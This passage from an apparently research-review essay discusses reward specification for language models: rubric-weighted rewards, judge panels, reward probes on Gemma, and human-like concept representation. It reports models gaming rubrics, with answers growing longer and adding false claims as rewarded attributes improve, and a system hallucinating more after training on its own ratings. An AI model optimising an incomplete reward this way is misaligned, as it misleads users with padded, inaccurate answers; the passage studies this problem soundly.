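About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% depended on avoiding faults or on whether a statement was true. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the attributes with little or no weight got worse as the others improved. Answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

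The researchers describe this explanation as correlational, because they didn't retrain the model with differently weighted rubrics. They also ran each configuration only once. The panel agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another, but this doesn't show whether its overall preferences between answers match theirs. Even so, when a panel reverses its verdict after seeing the rubric, that is good evidence that the rubric omits something the panel otherwise counts. A stronger judge wouldn't fix that omission, because it would only apply the same incomplete rubric more faithfully.

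### Does pretraining supply human concepts?

The hopeful view is that the model already contains the right concepts, and that these problems are about accessing them. Prasad and colleagues argue that a network that models its training data well should learn to represent the hidden variables that produced the data. For example, a model will predict a witness's description of a fight better if it represents whether someone acted cruelly. If the model has the concept before anyone designs a reward, the labels only have to pick it out. Prasad and colleagues add that a simple probe can express fewer functions than a full reward model, so fewer wrong ones will fit the labels. The right concept would then be much easier to identify than it was for Tien and colleagues' networks, which had to learn everything from comparisons.

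Their experiment gives this view some support. The untrained Gemma produced 256 responses to each suspect claim. When the probes chose among them, the chosen responses successfully corrected or retracted about 34% of the detected hallucinations. When Gemma rated its own responses from 1 to 10, the figure was about 22%. An earlier version of the system hallucinated more after being trained on Gemma's own ratings. Goodfire suggests that Gemma may hold information about whether a claim is true without using it, perhaps because ordinary training rewards fluent, confident answers, or because the parts that check facts have little influence on the parts that write.

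But the comparison is uneven, because the reward probes were trained on about 628,000 graded interventions, while Gemma produced its ratings without such training. Some of the probes' advantage may therefore come from the labels, and the experiment doesn't show that a handful of labels would be enough to find a concept.

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compared how people and models relate words to one another, including 213 words for emotions such as dread, love and alienation. Models trained to follow instructions matched people more closely than those without that training. This is encouraging for concepts like wellbeing, which depend partly on feelings. However, a model could place "dread" near "fear", as people do, and still misjudge whether a particular message would frighten someone.

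A positive similarity score also doesn't establish that a model and a person share a concept, because the score can have other causes. Language models can predict activity in the brain's language areas, but *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) points out that models trained on computer code achieve positive scores too, and that surface properties of the text account for some of the success.

*Abstraction Alignment* (2024) compared how models relate concepts with how formal human classifications relate them, and found recurring mismatches in image and language tasks. In a medical dataset, clinical experts also found differences between the categories they expected a model to learn and the ones written into the data, so a model could match the dataset perfectly and still differ from the clinicians.

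The panel's reversal in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment is perhaps the most interesting evidence for the hopeful view. Without a rubric, the judges penalised false and rambling answers that the rubric rewarded, so they could apply a broader idea of quality than the designers had written down. But if a model were trained on that overall judgement instead of the rubric, it would be optimising against the panel's errors too. Mahmoud and colleagues used the verdicts only to evaluate answers, so their experiment doesn't show how well those verdicts would work as a reward.

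Even if a language model judge had perfectly human concepts, the designer would still have to choose between theories of wellbeing, and the judge could not account for anything missing from the chat logs it receives.
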